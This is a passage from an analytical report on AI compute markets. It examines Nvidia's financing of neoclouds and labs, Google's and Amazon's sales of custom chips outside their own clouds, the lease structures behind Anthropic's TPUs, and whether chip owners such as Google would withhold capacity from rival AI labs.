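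Nvidia explains the arrangement by saying that frontier labs are growing faster than their ability to borrow. It says this is not circular financing, since OpenAI will pay the lease, but Fortune (2026) describes continuing worry among investors that money is moving in a circle. Nvidia is right about the lease, but it has also invested in OpenAI, so OpenAI can spend some of Nvidia's money on Nvidia's chips.

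The exclusivity matters more for custom chips. Companies that want to install TPUs, Trainium or Jalapeño need sites with power, which Nvidia describes as a critical constraint. Reserving one for a single supplier's chips is a form of foreclosure, though a mild one, because OpenAI has other sites and has kept its plans for 10 gigawatts of its own chips. OpenAI has also shown interest in TPUs, and it would almost certainly have to install any it used at another site.

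### Competition inquiries

Nvidia has disclosed that regulators in the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and elsewhere have asked how it allocates its supply. The main inquiries have produced few findings on that question.

- In the United States, the Justice Department took the lead on examining Nvidia in 2024. According to press reports, it was looking at whether Nvidia makes switching to other suppliers harder and penalizes buyers that don't use its chips exclusively. Nvidia responded that it wins on merit. The department hadn't brought a case by the end of 2025.
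- In the European Union, the Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a company whose software manages work on GPUs, without conditions in December 2024. France's competition authority, which had raided Nvidia's offices in 2023, was more critical. In a June 2024 opinion, it raised concerns about the industry's dependence on Nvidia's software and about Nvidia's investments in AI clouds such as CoreWeave.
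- In China, the market regulator announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the country's antimonopoly law. The case concerns conditions that the regulator had set when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, in 2020. They included supplying China on fair terms and not forcing buyers to take GPUs and networking together.

Only the Chinese finding went against Nvidia, but it came during a trade dispute with the United States, and export controls had already limited what Nvidia could sell in China, so it is weak evidence of how Nvidia treats American clouds and labs. The French concern is more relevant here, but it is an opinion about possible harm, not a finding that Nvidia broke the law. In its July 2026 filing, Nvidia mentioned government inquiries only in general terms and didn't expect them to seriously affect its business.

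### Has Nvidia spread ownership?

Nvidia has good reason to want many customers. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta can all replace some of its GPUs with their own chips. CoreWeave, Nebius and most governments can't, so they are safer customers. They also give labs somewhere else to rent chips. Nvidia's power may therefore have spread ownership of AI chips more widely than it would have if none of Nvidia's customers made competing chips.

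Consistent with this argument, Nvidia gives its guarantees to neoclouds and labs and expects the large clouds to find their own sites. But it would probably do the same if it cared only about selling more chips, because the large clouds can borrow cheaply without its help.

Nvidia's sales data are more useful because they divide data center revenue into sales to hyperscalers and sales to everyone else, including neoclouds, other companies and governments.

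| Quarter ending | Data center revenue | Hyperscalers | Everyone else | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $41.1 billion | $24.2 billion | $16.9 billion | 59% |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 57% |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 55% |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 56% |

Customers other than the hyperscalers accounted for 44% of this revenue in the latest quarter. At the end of 2025, companies other than the five hyperscalers owned 29% of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia's sales therefore seem to be reducing the hyperscalers' share of computing power, while captive chips increase it. The comparison is rough because revenue doesn't directly measure computing power and Nvidia may not define hyperscalers as Epoch AI does. Nvidia also moved one company into the category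 in 2026 and adjusted its earlier figures to match, so the shares in the table can't be compared with the "slightly over 50%" it gave investors for the quarter ending in January.

If this is right, a much weaker Nvidia could mean fewer independent clouds. Neoclouds might find GPUs easier to get because hyperscalers wanted fewer of them, but harder to finance because Nvidia had less money to offer. The loss of financing seems unlikely to outweigh the easier supply soon. Growing competition from custom chips gives Nvidia more reason to support neoclouds, and it can still afford to. Its gross profit was about $87 billion in the latest quarter, and in November it raised its forecast for revenue growth in the next fiscal year from 70% to 75%. Neoclouds would be in danger later if Nvidia's profits fell sharply and nobody else took over its guarantees.

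Nvidia may not have spread ownership very much. The hyperscalers' share of its revenue fell by only about three percentage points from July 2025 to October 2026, and in the latest quarter sales to them grew 23%, compared with 18% for sales to everyone else. Kress expects the other customers to provide roughly half of the business (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*), which would still leave about half for a handful of companies. Hyperscalers also use some of the chips sold to other customers. Nvidia partly attributes its growth among those customers to hyperscalers renting from AI clouds, as Microsoft does from CoreWeave.

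The companies that Nvidia supports also depend on it. Nvidia may be a neocloud's supplier, guarantor, shareholder and customer, so a neocloud that falls out with Nvidia could lose chips and financing at the same time. That risk gives it reason to hesitate before ordering a competitor's chips, even if Nvidia makes no threats. Labs that want an alternative to Google or Amazon can still rent capacity from CoreWeave, which is a separate company, but CoreWeave is little help to labs that want an alternative to Nvidia.

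Nvidia has therefore probably helped to spread ownership while keeping much of the power over allocation.

### How to tell whether custom chips have changed anything

If competition from custom chips were forcing Nvidia to cut prices, its gross margin should eventually fall. Its overall results show no sign of this so far. Nvidia reported a margin of 74.8% for the quarter ending in October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. It expects 71–72% for the following quarter, but that drop would be weak evidence of competition, because expensive memory and the launch of a new, more complex system could easily explain it.

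The prices individual buyers pay would be better evidence. The most useful comparison would be between two companies that order the same Nvidia system at the same time and in similar quantities, only one of which could realistically use a custom chip instead. If that company regularly paid less, custom chips would be the likely reason. Nvidia's contracts aren't public, so for now outsiders mostly have to rely on leaks and analysts' estimates.

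Nvidia could also compete by offering better terms without cutting its prices. Suppose there is a 10% chance (an invented figure) that it has to pay the full $105 billion in Ohio. The guarantee then has an expected cost of $10.5 billion, or 5% to 7% of the revenue from filling the site once. The guarantee is somewhat like a discount for OpenAI, but it wouldn't lower Nvidia's reported gross margin in the quarter when it sells the chips. The growth of guarantees in 2026 could therefore be an early sign of competition that doesn't show up in the margin. The evidence for this would be stronger if Nvidia offered better terms to labs with a custom chip available than to equally risky labs without one.

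The most revealing evidence on allocation will come from neoclouds that install Google's or Amazon's chips alongside Nvidia's. If they still get new GPUs as early as neoclouds that buy only from Nvidia, and on similar financing terms, then Nvidia either can't punish them or doesn't want to. If their deliveries start arriving later, the evidence would support a much stronger version of D1 than it does now.

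## Custom chips sold or placed outside their designer's cloud

Until 2026, a neocloud seeking an alternative to Nvidia had little chance of owning Google's or Amazon's chips, because both companies used their chips themselves or rented them out, as premise E3 of the entrenchment claim assumes. Google delivered its first TPU systems to customers' data centers in the second quarter of 2026, and Amazon plans to start selling Trainium systems in 2027. This supports premise D3 of the dispersal claim, that the owners of custom chips sell them or rent them out widely. But most of the large sales are still forecasts, and Google keeps a good deal of control over the chips it sells.

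### How much control leaves the designer

The table orders the possible arrangements from the most control for the designer to the least.

| Arrangement | Owner of the chip | Who picks the user | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Designer | Designer | MTIA at Meta, TPUs for Google DeepMind |
| Rental in the designer's own cloud | Designer | Designer, when it signs the contract | TPUs on Google Cloud, Trainium on Amazon's cloud |
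| Placement in another company's data center | Designer, alone or with a partner | Partly the designer | Google's joint venture with Blackstone (closest case) |
| Outright sale | Customer, or a company that leases to the customer | Customer | TPUs at Meta, TPUs leased to Anthropic |
| Resale by a rival cloud | Rival cloud | Rival cloud | TPUs at Oracle, from 2027 |

Resale comes last because it lets the buyer choose who uses the chips. Google still chooses the lab when it sells TPUs to one directly, but if it sells them to Oracle, Oracle can rent them to a lab that Google would have turned away.

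Some deals fit partly in two rows. ComSoc Techblog's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, described three ways of making money from TPUs: renting them out, selling systems directly to customers such as Anthropic, and selling through a cloud venture with the investment firm Blackstone. As a partner, Google presumably has some say over which customers the venture serves, even if the venture owns the chips.

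Microsoft is moving its Maia chips beyond internal use. It is courting large companies as customers, and Anthropic is reportedly in talks to rent the chips. Of the four companies' chips, only Meta's MTIA still seems to be reserved for internal use.

### Google's first sales

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that Google would begin delivering TPUs to "a select group of customers" in their own data centers (Alphabet, Google's parent company, *2026 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2026). Google Cloud's backlog, the value of its signed but unfulfilled contracts, had nearly doubled in three months to $462 billion. The backlog included TPU hardware sales for the first time, but most of it was still ordinary cloud contracts.

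Google recorded its first revenue from these orders, a small amount, in the second quarter. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, notes that Alphabet's finance chief didn't name the customers or describe the terms. The finance chief expected more of the revenue to arrive in 2027.

Kurian said that by the third quarter, TPU sales were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, reports that the division's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion. Kurian added that Google's ordinary cloud platform brought in the vast majority of that revenue. He also cited more than 100 significant TPU customers, but these customers start by renting TPUs in Google's cloud, so the figure is weak evidence of how many have bought any.

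### Meta, the neoclouds and Oracle

Meta is the best-documented case of TPUs running outside Google's buildings. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*, Meta was using TPUs to serve models in production in October 2026. A few months earlier, Meta had cancelled its own training chip and signed a multibillion-dollar TPU deal. The number of TPUs it has installed isn't public.

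Google is also trying to win over companies that built their businesses on Nvidia's GPUs. *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) described this effort in July, and by October Google had an agreement with Crux AI, an infrastructure provider, to offer TPU systems to customers. None of this yet shows how Nvidia treats a neocloud that installs a competitor's chips.

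Oracle's plan to offer TPUs in its own cloud could matter more to labs. The company announced on October 27, 2026, that it would start offering them in 2027 and add more over time. Deutscher (2026), in *Oracle brings Google’s TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations*, calls this Google's first supply of TPUs to another hyperscaler. Meta is also a hyperscaler by the definition used here, so Oracle is more precisely the first large cloud rival to get them. The TPUs will use Google's technology to exchange data with one another and Oracle's own network to connect to the rest of the data center.

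Oracle also intends to offer OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño. OpenAI has no cloud of its own, so it would go almost directly from designing a chip to letting another company rent it out.

### The reported OpenAI purchase

A day after Oracle's announcement, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) reported that OpenAI intended to buy TPUs. Its one unnamed source said the final terms weren't yet known, and both companies declined to comment. *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* also relied on one person, and its publisher, The Information, couldn't learn the price. The two sources might be the same person, so the reports together aren't much stronger evidence than either alone.

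The purchase is plausible. OpenAI needs far more computing power than it has, and its chip team includes people who worked on TPUs at Google. The purchase would be important evidence for D3, because OpenAI is probably Google DeepMind's most direct competitor. But its size and delivery date are unknown, so the calculations below don't include a separate number of chips for the purchase.

### Trainium outside Amazon's data centers

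Amazon is more than a year behind Google in selling its chips outside its own cloud. According to Chen (2026), in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*, Jassy first indicated that Amazon might sell Trainium to data centers it doesn't operate during an earnings call at the end of July 2026. He confirmed the plan on the next call, in October. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) gives late 2027 as the date of the first shipments, which will be complete systems. As of December 2026, a lab can rent Trainium from Amazon but can't yet install it in its own data center.

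Amazon has made some preparations for selling its Trainium chips outside its cloud. Its engineers are testing them in data centers that Amazon didn't build and with other companies' networking equipment. Amazon also separated the chip group from its cloud business in December 2025. Xie and colleagues explain that the group now has its own profit and loss account and reports to Jassy, not to the head of the cloud. The separation may make outside sales easier, because the cloud's managers might prefer to keep scarce chips for their own customers.

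SemiAnalysis puts the price of a Trainium3 at $20,000 to $25,000, compared with about $53,000 for Nvidia's GB200. The gap is much smaller per unit of computing power, because a Trainium3 counts as about 1.3 H100e and a GB200 as about 2.5. Trainium3 therefore costs roughly $15,000 to $19,000 per H100e and the GB200 about $21,000, which would make Trainium3 about 10% to 25% cheaper per unit of peak performance. Xie and colleagues also report that Trainium3 beats Nvidia's newer GB300 on performance per dollar in their firm's inference benchmark.

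Software is a bigger obstacle for a small buyer. The startup Reactor began moving one model to Amazon's Trainium chips in March 2026 and had it running within a couple of months, with help from Amazon employees and AI coding agents. Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia's hardware. Amazon has agreed to pay $7.5 billion for most of the technology and team of Decart AI, which makes tools for running the same software on different chips.

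Peter DeSantis, the executive in charge of Amazon's chips, expects the main difficulty to be getting enough supply from TSMC. If he is right, Amazon will have to decide how many of its Trainium chips to sell and how many to put in its own data centers.

### How Anthropic's TPUs are financed

Google's largest known transfer of TPUs is to Anthropic, and it depends on an unusual set of leases and guarantees. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems.

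The borrower is AI XPV Platform, a special purpose vehicle like the hypothetical one described earlier. It buys the racks with the investors' money and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt. The racks serve as collateral in case Anthropic stops paying. The investors release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and should have paid out about $24 billion by the summer of 2027.

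The debt has three parts, called tranches, with different claims on the money:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

Suppose Anthropic defaulted when the vehicle still owed $25 billion on A1 and A2, and the racks then sold for $10 billion (both figures are invented). The $10 billion would go to the A1 and A2 investors, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $15 billion, and the B investors would get nothing from the sale. Broadcom's maximum exposure is reportedly $29 billion.

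Broadcom's guarantee lowers the interest rate on the debt without requiring Broadcom to lend the $30 billion itself. A2's rate is 2.75 percentage points lower than B's, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion. Part of that saving comes from A2 being repaid first, so the guarantee alone saves less than $660 million.

#### The buildings

Anthropic also needs data centers for the racks. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them, with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. Fluidstack, a neocloud, will lease the buildings and provide the capacity to Anthropic. Lenders may doubt that Fluidstack can keep paying rent for years, so Google has promised to cover part of their losses if it doesn't.

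The details vary by site. At the 378-megawatt Lake Mariner site, the developer TeraWulf constructs the buildings and Fluidstack signs an initial ten-year lease. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay to end it. In return, Google received the right to buy TeraWulf shares. The project's debt carries 7.75% interest, so lenders see considerable risk even with Google's support.

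These guarantees resemble Nvidia's support for neoclouds and for OpenAI's site in Ohio. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing power, at least if established companies keep backing part of the risk. Without a supplier's backing, a lab would probably have to pay closer to the 8.5% on the B tranche, and it might not be able to borrow at this scale.

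#### Rent paid with debt

Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic too. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that Anthropic published in October 2026 when it applied to list its shares. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a fee every quarter. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of these fees in notes, which are promises to pay later, so Anthropic can use the equipment before paying that part of the rent in cash.

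The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter. After three years, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.31 billion. Notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement carry 13%, which would bring the same debt to about $1.47 billion. It isn't clear whether this equipment includes any of the racks that AI XPV Platform buys, so the $42 billion and the $34.5 billion shouldn't be added together.

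#### Who owns these TPUs?

Anthropic seems to legally own few chips, although Kurian calls it a direct customer and its $21 billion in orders with Broadcom looked like purchases. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) found that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. At the price Morgan Stanley expects for 2027, that would buy less than 20 megawatts of TPUs. Anthropic had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started yet.

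As with the hypothetical vehicle, the racks are best counted as Anthropic's while Anthropic pays for them. After a default, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale. Google would be an obvious buyer because few companies have software ready for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, and Google has the most. At Lake Mariner, Google could also take over the building. So Anthropic controls many TPUs that might return to Google if Anthropic defaulted.

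Anthropic is likely to control more of these chips. In April 2026, it announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity from 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centers. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone hope to use the leasing structure for more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028, and OpenAI is a possible customer.

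### What Google keeps after a sale

Once a TPU is in a customer's data center, Google can't easily give it to someone else, but Google still has several kinds of influence over the customer.

Google decides what the next TPU will be good at, and it designs TPUs primarily for its own models. A customer whose models develop in a different direction may find the next generation less useful, as Meta did with its unusual Nvidia servers.

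Google also supplies the software. Kurian describes a TPU system as hardware plus system software, compilers and optical networking. Buyers need new compiler versions as models change, and most of the people who can write them work at Google.

This dependence is getting weaker. The programs that serve models on TPUs used to rely on JAX, Google's own AI framework. In October 2026, Google announced versions of two widely used serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, that work directly with PyTorch, the framework most labs outside Google use. Most PyTorch models now run on TPUs without a rewrite. This makes it easier both to start using TPUs and to switch away from them, since much of the same code will run on a GPU.

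Repairs probably give Google some influence too. TPU systems use Google's own links between chips, so a customer can't replace a broken part with one from another supplier. The amount depends on the service contract and on whether the customer has bought spares.

Control over future supply is the most valuable thing Google keeps. Pichai said in July that Google's first priority was "allocating what we need to compete at the frontier" of AI development. Sales to others would depend on demand, supply constraints and the needs of Google's own models. A customer that has built its software and data centers around TPUs could therefore have to wait behind DeepMind for the next generation.

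Contracts might also limit what a buyer can do with its TPUs. A ban on reselling them, or on renting them to certain companies, would let Google keep some control over who uses the chips even after selling them outright. Oracle clearly has permission to rent TPUs out. Anthropic's published contracts have large sections blacked out, including the prices, and Google hasn't described its terms with Meta.

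#### The comparison with Nvidia

After it sells a GPU, Nvidia also still controls the product roadmap, the main software and the order in which customers get chips. It has restricted some customers more than Google is known to have done, for example by reserving OpenAI's Ohio site almost exclusively for Nvidia systems.

But a company that no longer needs its GPUs can find another user for them fairly easily, because many clouds and labs already use Nvidia's chips. TPUs have few owners so far, although Oracle and the neoclouds could change that within a year or two.

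Nvidia also has no frontier lab that needs the same chips, and it earns more from each sale. Morgan Stanley's forecast for TPU sales, discussed below, assumes a gross margin of 30%, or about $8 billion of gross profit per gigawatt. At Huang's prices and a 75% margin, Nvidia would earn about $22 billion of gross profit per gigawatt. Google therefore gives up less profit than Nvidia when it turns a buyer away, and it can use the chips itself.

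### Outside sales and Google's own fleet

Morgan Stanley published its forecast of Google's TPU sales in August 2026. The last column below converts the forecast into H100e using 1.3 to 1.7 million per gigawatt, the range given earlier for Meta's and Microsoft's chips. Newer TPUs may well deliver more per gigawatt.

| Period | TPU systems sold | Google's revenue from them | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
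| Second half of 2026 | 0.3 GW | Not given | 0.4–0.5 million H100e |
| 2027 | 3.2 GW | $84 billion | 4.2–5.4 million H100e |
| 2028 | 4.2 GW | $108 billion | 5.5–7.1 million H100e |

If the forecast is right, Google will sell more TPU computing power in 2027 than it owned at the end of 2025 (3.7 million H100e). The forecast is so far based on two quarters of actual sales, and limited supply could keep sales below it.

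Google's own fleet is growing quickly too. Alphabet expects capital spending of about $200 billion in 2026. In the first quarter, about 60% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers, which would mean roughly $120 billion for the year. At a 30% margin, the TPUs that Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell in the second half of 2026 would cost about $5.5 billion to make, less than 5% of that server spending. The TPUs sold in 2027 would cost about $59 billion to make, or about half of Google's 2026 server spending. That spending also covers Nvidia GPUs and ordinary machines, and it will probably rise in 2027. So Google will probably keep most of its TPUs, but outsiders could get a substantial minority.

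Google's sales figures may also leave out some TPUs. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to get 1.4 million H100e from its Broadcom orders in 2026, roughly three times what Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell in the second half of the year. The gap probably exists because Broadcom records these sales as its own revenue. Insider Monkey's *Broadcom’s Anthropic Ramp Puts Google’s TPU Business in a Different Light* reports that Broadcom told investors in September it would speed up Ironwood shipments to Anthropic in its fourth quarter. Some chips could appear in both counts, since Kurian also describes Anthropic as Google's customer.

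### What has spread so far

Sales on this scale could stop a larger share of custom chips from concentrating ownership. In the earlier example with 18 million H100e of custom chips, companies other than the hyperscalers would need to own about 3 million to keep the hyperscalers' share of all computing power at 71%. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Google will sell 4.6 to 5.9 million H100e by the end of 2027. But Meta and Oracle are hyperscalers, so the chips they buy don't count toward the 3 million. If they bought half of what Google sells, other buyers would get between 2.3 and 3 million, plus any chips that Broadcom sells separately.

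Ownership has therefore begun to spread beyond the hyperscalers, mainly to one lab. Anthropic may control more than a million H100e of TPUs when current deliveries end, though it would hold them through leases and rely on Broadcom's credit. Most other known or reported buyers are also very large. A university or small lab can still rent a TPU, but there is little sign that it can buy one.

The power to allocate chips has started to move from Nvidia to Google, but Nvidia still has far more of it. Even if Nvidia's data center sales stopped growing after the quarter ending in October 2026, they would total about $430 billion a year. The $84 billion in sales forecast for Google in 2027 would then be about a sixth of the two companies' combined sales. Google's share of the computing power would be higher if TPUs are cheaper for the same performance.

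A second chip seller helps a buyer most when it will supply chips that the first won't. Anthropic and Meta can already use offers from Nvidia and Google to bargain with the other company to some extent, and OpenAI may soon be able to. A smaller lab may be turned down by both, since both choose their customers and are likely to run short of chips at the same time because they both need wafers and packaging from TSMC. Such a lab may gain more from Oracle than from Google's direct sales, because Oracle has no model of its own to protect from competitors and will have TPUs to rent from 2027.

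## Whether a chip owner would withhold capacity from rival labs

Google, unlike Oracle, has its own model, Gemini, which competes with the labs that rent or buy its TPUs. Dependence on Google would harm these labs most if Google used its control over chips to hold them back. This is called foreclosure, which means denying a rival an input it needs or supplying it only on worse terms.

The European Commission's 2008 guidelines on non-horizontal mergers set out three questions that competition economists ask about foreclosure: whether the owner can withhold the input, whether it would make more money by doing so, and whether its rivals would become so much weaker that competition suffers. The worry is serious only if all three answers are yes. For AI chips, the second question is the hardest, because the answer depends on whether chips are scarce and where else a rival lab could get computing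 capacity.

### Refusal, price, delay and priority

An owner can withhold capacity in at least four ways:

- Refusal: it turns the lab away or doesn't renew its contract.
- Worse prices: it charges the lab more than it charges a customer of similar size that doesn't compete with it.
- Later access: it rents the lab older chips while its own researchers use the new ones. If a dollar buys 30% more performance each year, as in the earlier break-even example, a six-month delay is like paying about 14% more for new capacity.
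- Internal priority: in a shortage, it gives its own teams what they need and rents out the rest.

Outsiders would probably hear about a refusal, but contract prices are mostly secret. Internal priority is the hardest to judge, because a company that serves itself first may leave a lab short of capacity without wishing to harm anyone. Comparing the lab's treatment with that of customers that don't compete with the owner would help. If Google cut a bank's allocation and a lab's by the same proportion, it would be rationing, but foreclosure would be the more likely explanation if it cut only the lab's.

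Contracts limit a chip owner's ability to withhold capacity. On Microsoft's earnings call in January 2026, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said the company had sold the GPUs in some of its largest contracts for their entire useful life. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and when a lab grows at that rate, three-quarters of the capacity it uses in December is capacity it didn't have the previous December. A cloud company could therefore hold a lab back without breaking any existing contract by selling it no additional capacity, unless the lab had reserved its future capacity early.

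### Why withholding might or might not pay

Robert Bork and other scholars associated with the University of Chicago argued that the owner of an essential input usually has little to gain from withholding it from rivals, because it can already collect its profit through the price. If a lab would make more money from a chip than the owner would, the owner does better by renting the chip to the lab at a high price and taking part of the difference.

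Steven Salop and David Scheffman gave the main reply in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). The owner can benefit without driving its rival out of the market. If the rival's costs go up, it will charge more or sell less, and some of its customers will move. The owner can also profit from this immediately, whereas a company that starts a price war has to lose money first.

In 1990, Janusz Ordover, Garth Saloner and Salop added that when one supplier stops selling to a rival, the remaining suppliers face less competition and can raise their prices. If Google stopped renting out TPUs, for instance, cloud providers with Nvidia's chips could charge Anthropic more. Critics pointed out that the supplier that stopped selling would be tempted to return at the higher price, which would bring the price down again. Google would be less tempted during a shortage, because it can use all its TPUs itself.

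### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a chip owner that also sells its own model rents capacity to a rival lab for $10 billion a year. The capacity costs the owner $6.5 billion, so it makes $3.5 billion. The lab uses the capacity to earn $20 billion in sales. After paying the rent and $5.5 billion for staff and other costs, the lab makes $4.5 billion. If the owner served all of those customers itself at the same costs, without the rent, it would make $8 billion.

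Now the owner refuses to supply the lab, and the lab can't find capacity anywhere else. It loses the $20 billion in sales. Some of its customers move to the owner's model, but others choose a third lab or do without. If d is the share of the lost sales that moves to the owner, withholding pays when

d × $8 billion > $3.5 billion

so d has to be above 44%. That is a lot in a market with several good models. The table shows how the answer changes with the circumstances.

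| Case | Profit the owner gives up | Gain if every customer moved to it | Share that must move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab has no other supplier | $3.5 billion | $8 billion | 44% |
| The lab replaces 80% of the capacity elsewhere | $3.5 billion | $1.6 billion | Withholding can't pay |
| The owner holds 20% of the lab's shares | $4.4 billion | $8 billion | 55% |
| Another customer would pay $9 billion for the same chips | $1 billion | $5.5 billion | 18% |

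The lab's access to another supplier has the biggest effect on whether withholding is profitable. If the lab can replace more than about 56% of the capacity, the owner loses money by withholding, even if every customer the lab loses moves to the owner's model. A stake in the lab matters less in this example. It adds $0.9 billion, a fifth of the lab's $4.5 billion profit, to the rent the owner loses.

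In the last case, a shortage, refusing the lab costs the owner only $1 billion because someone else is waiting for the chips. The owner also gains less, since it can't rent out the chips it needs for the customers who move. Withholding still becomes far more tempting, just when the lab will have the most trouble finding capacity elsewhere. If the lab could replace 80% of the withheld capacity, though, the required share would rise from 18% to 91%.

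The lab might find replacement capacity more easily than it seems. The customer that takes the owner's chips may no longer need the capacity it had planned to rent from another cloud, and the lab could rent it.

### How Microsoft and Google divide scarce chips

Microsoft has given the clearest public account of how a chip owner puts its own needs ahead of its cloud customers'. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, told investors in January 2026 that new GPUs go first to Microsoft's own applications, mainly its Copilot assistants for office work and programming. Its research and product teams come next, and the remainder goes to Azure, its cloud. Azure's revenue had grown by 39% in the latest quarter. Hood said it would have grown by more than 40% if Azure had received all the GPUs installed in the last two quarters.

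Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that a new Copilot customer is as important to the company as a new Azure customer, and that he didn't want to maximize only one business. A few months earlier, quoted in CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*, he had defended turning down some business by saying that Microsoft needs to fund its own research and models. In July 2026, Microsoft was still reporting more demand than it could meet.

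Microsoft rations Azure because it expects to earn more from Copilot over time. This does not appear to be an attempt to weaken labs, since OpenAI alone accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts in January. A lab could still lose capacity to Copilot without anyone at Microsoft considering the lab.

Google's order of priority is more worrying for labs because it puts their competitor, DeepMind, first. On Alphabet's April 2026 call, Pichai said that Google Cloud's revenue would have been higher if it could have met demand. On the July call, according to AllMind's transcript, he said that Search, YouTube and Cloud come after frontier development. Within Cloud, Google gives priority to running its own models for business customers and to its own products, such as data analysis and cybersecurity.

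A lab that wants to rent TPUs as plain infrastructure is therefore near the end of the list. Pichai said Google was increasingly trying to meet this kind of demand by putting TPUs in data centers run by customers or other companies, as in the Blackstone venture. So the outside sales that support the dispersal claim are partly a result of rationing, because they let Google keep more of its own data center space for Gemini.

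#### Evidence that Google isn't withholding

At a conference in March 2026, Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said Google Cloud would again get about half, or just over half, of Google's machine-learning computing power that year (Alphabet, 2026). If DeepMind's models still take up 35% of Cloud's half, as Epoch AI guessed for 2025, about a third of Google's total is left for Cloud's other uses, including other AI labs, banks, retailers and Google's other cloud products.

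Still, a third of the world's largest fleet is a lot of computing power, and some of it goes to Google's most direct competitors. Anthropic trains and runs models on it, and OpenAI signed up for Google's cloud in 2025.

Google has also paid other companies for capacity to keep supplying its customers. Ashkenazi said in July that it would rent more in the third quarter, which would reduce Cloud's profit margin. The deal for SpaceX's GPUs seems to be part of this effort. Pichai said that some very large cloud customers needed help through the shortage, and that a few expensive months were worth it for a contract that would last years. He didn't name the customers, so they may not be labs, but if Google were trying to withhold capacity from rivals, it could easily have used the shortage as an excuse to turn these customers away.

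#### Amazon, and the smaller labs

There seems to be no documented case of Amazon giving its own models priority over its cloud customers' models, though it has been short of chips. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission, quotes Amazon telling investors in October 2024 that almost everyone had less AI capacity than demand, mainly because chips were in short supply.

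The same report quotes internal documents that suggest startups lose out in a shortage. In 2023, a cloud company that the FTC doesn't name wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed GPUs for short periods and couldn't commit to long contracts. According to another internal document, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs, which encouraged hoarding.

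The cloud companies in these documents favored customers that signed big, long contracts. The leading labs sign the biggest contracts, so this rationing protects the competitors that most threaten a chip owner and hurts small labs that are no threat to it.

### Who has a reason to withhold?

Google has the strongest motive to withhold capacity, because Gemini could win over customers that a rival lab couldn't serve. How many it would win depends on the rival. In May 2026, Epoch AI thought DeepMind was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software largely on its own, and Pichai acknowledged in July that Google had to improve there. Many programmers who couldn't get enough of Anthropic's Claude would probably have gone to OpenAI. Google was training Gemini 4 at the time, and a better Gemini would win more of the customers a rival couldn't serve.

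However, Google would give up money by withholding capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, Cloud earned $11.12 billion of Alphabet's $40.58 billion operating income, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That is 27%, though only part of it comes from labs. Pichai has also said that selling TPUs gives Google economies of scale, which help pay for the next generation.

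Google also has a stake in Anthropic to protect. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet reported $37.7 billion of income from outside its operations, mainly because its shares in private companies had gained value on paper. Google Cloud's operating income that quarter was $6.6 billion. Alphabet didn't say which companies were responsible for the gains, but Anthropic, whose annualized revenue more than tripled that quarter, is the most likely source. If so, Google has more to lose by withholding capacity from Anthropic than the example suggests, because a lab's share price reflects many years of expected profit and the example counted only one. Paper gains can reverse, however, and by the third quarter Alphabet was reporting an $8.66 billion loss on its shareholdings.

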